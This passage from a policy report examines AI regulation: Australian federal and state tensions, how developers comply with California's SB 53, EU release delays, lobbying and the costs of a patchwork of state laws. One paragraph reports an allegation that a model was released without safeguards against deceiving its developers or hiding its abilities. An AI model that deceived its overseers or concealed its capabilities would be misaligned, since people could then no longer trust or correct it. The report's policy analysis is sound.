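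The more immediate conflict is over data centres. In *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, the federal government promises that its standards will "complement, not duplicate" state planning approvals. But the Northern Territory government has called federal plans to prevent new gas-fired power stations an "overreach", according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*. The territory has less legal protection than a state, because the federal Parliament can legislate for territories on any subject.

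### Whether states should wait

In *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, the Productivity Commission, the Commonwealth's independent economic adviser, argues for national rules. It says that differences between states too often "stymie investment", and that a state may set rules that attract the benefits of a data centre while leaving others with the costs. This argument is strongest for electricity, since most states share a grid. It is weaker for work safety, where a bad rule mostly affects businesses and workers in the state that made it. Employers still gain from uniform safety rules, and a state that waits for Safe Work Australia avoids writing a duty that it may soon have to rewrite.

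The record since 2024 favours state action. The Commonwealth abandoned its planned guardrails after fifteen months, and a state that had waited for them would still have had no guardrails. A state that relied on the December 2025 plan would have seen ministers add workplace AI to their priorities the following July. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, told the parliamentary inquiry that existing workplace rules did not adequately protect staff from surveillance, job losses or the use of their work to train AI.

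But New South Wales gained less from moving early than its parliament intended. Workers there still appear to lack the new protections, and businesses know the wording of their duties but not when they take effect. If the state had started the two duties on a fixed date and made only the access power wait for guidelines, it could already be learning how the workload test works in practice.

This debate includes almost no evidence about AI developers. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory incident reporting, Xinhua reported, but he was talking about a national rule while apologising for a breach. No developer appears to have published what the New South Wales law would cost it, changed a product because of the law, or withheld one from the state. Without this evidence, neither side can show whether differing state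 rules on AI at work deter developers or merely inconvenience employers.

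## How developers respond: compliance, lobbying and choice of jurisdiction

A company facing a new AI rule has to decide whether to prepare for it or wait to see whether it survives. The better choice depends on the cost of preparing, the consequences of being late and the chance that the rule will never apply.

### Preparing or waiting

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state law is due to impose duties in eighteen months, and a company can prepare on time for $2 million. If the company waits and the law applies, it will spend $3 million on rushed preparation and, on average, another $1 million on penalties. If legislators drop the law or postpone it indefinitely, which has probability q, waiting costs nothing. Preparing costs $2 million either way, while waiting costs 4(1 − q) million dollars on average, so waiting is cheaper when q exceeds one half.

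Some early work may keep its value. Suppose legislators always replace the law if they drop it, and $1 million of the company's work counts under the replacement. Preparing then costs $(2 − q) million on average, where q is the chance that legislators drop the law, and waiting is cheaper only when q exceeds two thirds. If all the work carried over, preparing would never cost more than waiting. Companies lost much of their early work when Colorado rewrote its law, but little when the EU postponed its rules.

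Repeated postponement raises q. Suppose the company initially puts q at 30% and believes that legislators are twice as likely to postpone a law they will eventually drop as one they will eventually apply. Each postponement then doubles the odds that the law will never apply. The first raises q to 46%, so preparing is still cheaper. The second raises it to 63%, and waiting becomes cheaper unless half the work can be reused. After a third, q is 77% and waiting is cheaper even if half the work can be reused. Legislators may postpone a law to give companies more time to prepare, but each postponement also gives companies a reason to wait, and those that waited can then argue that they need another postponement.

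In the example, the company can only guess q, but real companies also lobby to raise it. The example also leaves out customers, who may demand compliance before any regulator does. Nobody appears to have counted how many companies prepared for Colorado's first law and how many waited.

The choice is easier when preparing is cheap. If preparing cost $200,000 instead of $2 million, waiting would make sense only if q exceeded 95%. The largest AI developers were close to that position when California's SB 53 took effect.

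### What developers published for California

By December 2025, the month before SB 53 applied, twelve companies had published policies on the risks of their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies had been publishing such policies voluntarily since September 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thought the companies covered by SB 53 were "basically already doing these things".

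Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's AI safety law took effect. It was the first major developer to set out its plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

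California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, OpenAI's compliance was publicly disputed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI could have broken state law.

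OpenAI answered that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the same documents unambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed by early December.

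OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the company's safety framework under California law and as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI wrote it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

Both companies therefore now have one document for regulators and another for their own policy. That makes sense for a company that wants to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it changes its mind. But breaking the voluntary policy no longer clearly breaks SB 53. A company could have protected itself from the same accusation from the start by writing vaguer promises.

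Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. SB 53 does not prevent this, because a company may change even the framework the law requires if it publishes the change and its reasons.

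### How thorough the frameworks are

The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The experts thought the published frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear rule on who could stop a release. The experts relied mostly on public information, so the grades partly reflect how much a company discloses. xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

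The panel credited xAI with some useful thresholds, but found no procedure linking a breach of them to a decision about release. Bullock called xAI's framework "barebones" and argued that California has no realistic way to demand more, since a company can satisfy the law with general statements on each required topic. The experts' grades and Bullock's criticism both suggest that SB 53 did little to improve the weakest framework among the leading American developers.

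California may still ask for more detail. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* listed the frameworks' level of detail as one of the choices the state faces in implementing the law. An attorney general who rejected a vague framework would be testing how much detail the statute's words "describe" and "approaches" can be read to require.

Leading developers appear to comply with the frontier laws nationally. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a separate framework for each state, and no developer appears to have limited a frontier model to some states because of these laws. Food companies likewise relabelled their products nationwide to comply with Vermont's labelling law. OpenAI has also combined California's list of risks with the EU's, which adds large-scale manipulation of people.

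Publishing one document costs little, however, and companies may behave differently when duties are more expensive. Illinois's yearly audits do not begin until 2028. A company could easily limit Colorado's notices and reviews to people in Colorado, but there is no evidence yet on whether companies will do so.

### Delayed releases in Europe

Companies often warn that regulation will lead them to release products late or not at all. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

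The researchers found 68 delays or non-releases, a total that appears to count the EU and the UK separately. They tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train models on personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text products.

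The study found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that people were blaming OpenAI's delays on the AI Act, Apple's on the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large platforms) and Meta's on data protection law. None of the AI Act's duties applied yet. A company might still hold a product back because it expects a rule, but that motive is hard to separate from caution about laws already in force.

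In May 2024 Meta sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train AI on their public posts unless they objected. After Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected to the plan, Meta paused it, calling the decision "a step backwards for European innovation", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Meta then withheld its next image-and-text model from the EU.

Other companies' delays were shorter:

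- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model on one widely used index, reached EU users of the web app 71 days after Americans, in May 2024. Software developers in the EU had access from the first day.
- Google's AI Overviews, which put generated summaries above search results, arrived about nine months after the American launch, and at first in only eight member states.
- Apple released its Apple Intelligence features on EU iPhones in spring 2025, after blaming "regulatory uncertainties" created by the Digital Markets Act, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.
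- OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU or the UK. An opinion article in Fortune (2025) presented this as the latest casualty of European regulation, but OpenAI opened Sora to both at the end of February 2025.

GovAI had to rely on public sources, including the companies' own explanations. A company that wants looser rules has reason to blame regulators for a delay rather than admit that its product was not ready, so the figure of 56 may be too high. It could also be too low, because a company may say nothing about a legal problem it does not want regulators to notice.

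A delay caused by regulation may mean that the law is working. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that if companies cannot guarantee that their products respect the law, consumers "are not missing out". Euroconsumers, which represents people in four EU countries, also wanted authorities to give companies clear guidance, according to Euronews (2025). Guidance probably matters, since GovAI's researchers thought the EU had more delays than the UK partly because it was slower to explain how its data protection rules, which are very similar to the UK's, applied to language models.

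Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. In June, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, and GovAI suggested that US national security policy might now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does.

### The EU's code of practice

Developers have also responded differently to European rules. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and a developer that signs and follows it has an accepted way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, the leading French developer, signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the part on copyright. Meta refused to sign and argued that the code went beyond the Act.

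Meta refused to sign the code, but it has the same legal duties under the Act and must show compliance some other way. Signing is also weak evidence that a company follows the code. *AI Safety Index* found that Mistral had published no safety framework, although *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released models, cites Mistral's commitment to the code as a sign of early momentum in Europe. Until the Commission's power to fine took effect, a signatory that did not follow the code risked only its reputation.

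### Whether companies have left a US state

No leading developer appears to have withdrawn a general-purpose model from a US state because of an AI law, but companies have made narrower withdrawals. After Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, the company behind Ash, a therapy chatbot, blocked users in the state and showed them a message urging them to write to their legislators. In 2022 Meta switched off face filters and similar effects in Illinois and Texas, which both restrict the use of biometric data, while calling the legal threat unjustified.

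In both cases a company could remove one feature, or one small product, at a modest cost. Withdrawing a general-purpose model from a state would cost far more, because the developer would lose every customer there, including businesses that operate in several states. A developer would also gain little by leaving Illinois or New York if it still trained and sold frontier models in California.

Predictions that companies would leave Colorado have not come true so far, but they have not been properly tested because nobody has enforced the state's 2024 AI law. Many technology companies said the law would lead firms to avoid doing business in the state, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Palantir, a data-analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026 but gave no public reason. Moving would not have exempted it, because the law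 covered companies that did business in Colorado wherever they were based.

### Choosing a court or a home

Choosing where to release a product is one kind of forum shopping. Companies can also try to choose a favourable court, but those challenging a state AI law have little choice, because they normally have to sue the state's officials in a federal court in that state. xAI did so in Colorado and Minnesota, with opposite results. A company has more control over when it sues, and xAI's timing counted against it in Minnesota.

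Where a company is based also matters less under AI laws than under some older ones. The American frontier laws put duties on companies that train very large models, so a company that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin would keep those duties if it still sold in California. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a company deals mainly with the regulator of the member state where it has its main European office. Ireland became the main regulator for Meta and several other American technology companies that way. Critics long accused the Irish commission of leniency, but it also stopped Meta's training plan.

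The AI Act leaves developers of general-purpose models little choice of regulator, because the Commission's AI Office supervises them wherever they have their offices. Manufacturers of products such as medical devices still have a choice, because they can seek a certificate from an approved body in any member state. As more bodies win approval, some manufacturers may look for the most lenient one. It is too early for evidence of this, because the Act's duties on such products have not begun.

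### Choosing which government to lobby

Developers have much more freedom to choose which legislature to lobby. Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047 in 2024 and opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025 through three groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta also pressed for federal preemption in 2025, warning that fragmented state laws would make compliance harder. These positions fit an aim of less regulation better than a wish for uniform rules, because the preemption Congress was considering in 2025 came with no federal rules to replace the state ones.

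Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. It preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but thought that powerful AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. In December it again asked Congress for a national transparency standard, with duties similar to those it was already meeting in California.

OpenAI proposed something similar on 2 June 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill. Its blueprint recommended what it called "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, explains that this means Congress should build a national law from the California, New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI also wanted a stronger federal institution for frontier model safety. For a company that already complies with SB 53, a federal copy of that law would add little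 compliance cost. If the copy also barred stricter state laws, it would protect the company from further state regulation.

The main objection to using SB 53 as the national rule is that a federal ceiling would lock in the law's weaknesses until Congress acted again. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and no minimum standard for those commitments. A company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would not have to reduce it. These weaknesses are tolerable in a state law because other states can improve on it, as Illinois did with audits.

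Industry had already helped make the state laws less demanding. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. Legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the strictest state proposals had failed and that those mirroring industry practice had become law. In the earlier example's terms, lobbying lowered the cost of preparing rather than raising the chance that the law would disappear. That helps explain why developers complied with SB 53 without contesting it, while xAI sued over Colorado's more demanding law.

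Some of the industry's money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national AI rule instead of many state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

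It is impossible to say how much of this money went to preemption, because the committees have several aims. The sums do show that some donors consider preemption important. Congress has still not preempted any state AI law.

### What a patchwork costs

Supporters of preemption often cite the cost of complying with many different state laws. The best-known estimate is about privacy, not AI. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include large technology companies, estimated that fifty state privacy laws could cost businesses outside each state between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

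The estimate adds up what each state's law would cost companies based in other states. It therefore includes the basic cost of protecting privacy, which companies would also pay under an equally strict federal law. It also assumes that every state passes a law, but only about twenty had done so four years later, and many of those laws borrowed heavily from one another. It leaves out any benefit to the people whose data the laws protect. It is better evidence of what privacy regulation might cost than of what differences between state laws cost.

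Suppose complying with one state's frontier law costs a developer $2 million, and adapting the same documents for two more states costs $100,000 each, for a total of $2.2 million. A single national law that also cost $2 million would save the developer $200,000. Adding up what each state law would cost on its own gives $6 million, which wrongly suggests a saving of $4 million. The three laws share text, so the lower figure is more plausible for frontier developers, at least until Illinois's audits begin. The saving would probably be larger for a company that sells hiring software in both Colorado and California, because those states' rules differ more.

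Cost estimates can also be too high if they ignore what companies already do. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, used a figure from a study for the European Commission to predict that the EU AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, objected that the figure described companies that were doing none of the required work before the law. For a developer that had voluntarily published a safety policy since 2023, SB 53 presumably added much less than the full cost of its safety work.

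No frontier developer appears to have published what the state laws cost it, so the debate relies on estimates like these and on companies' own warnings. The estimates also count laws without accounting for the order in which they are passed. A company that prepared for Colorado's 2024 law and is now preparing for its 2026 replacement is paying twice in one state, and a count of differences between states would not include that repeated cost.
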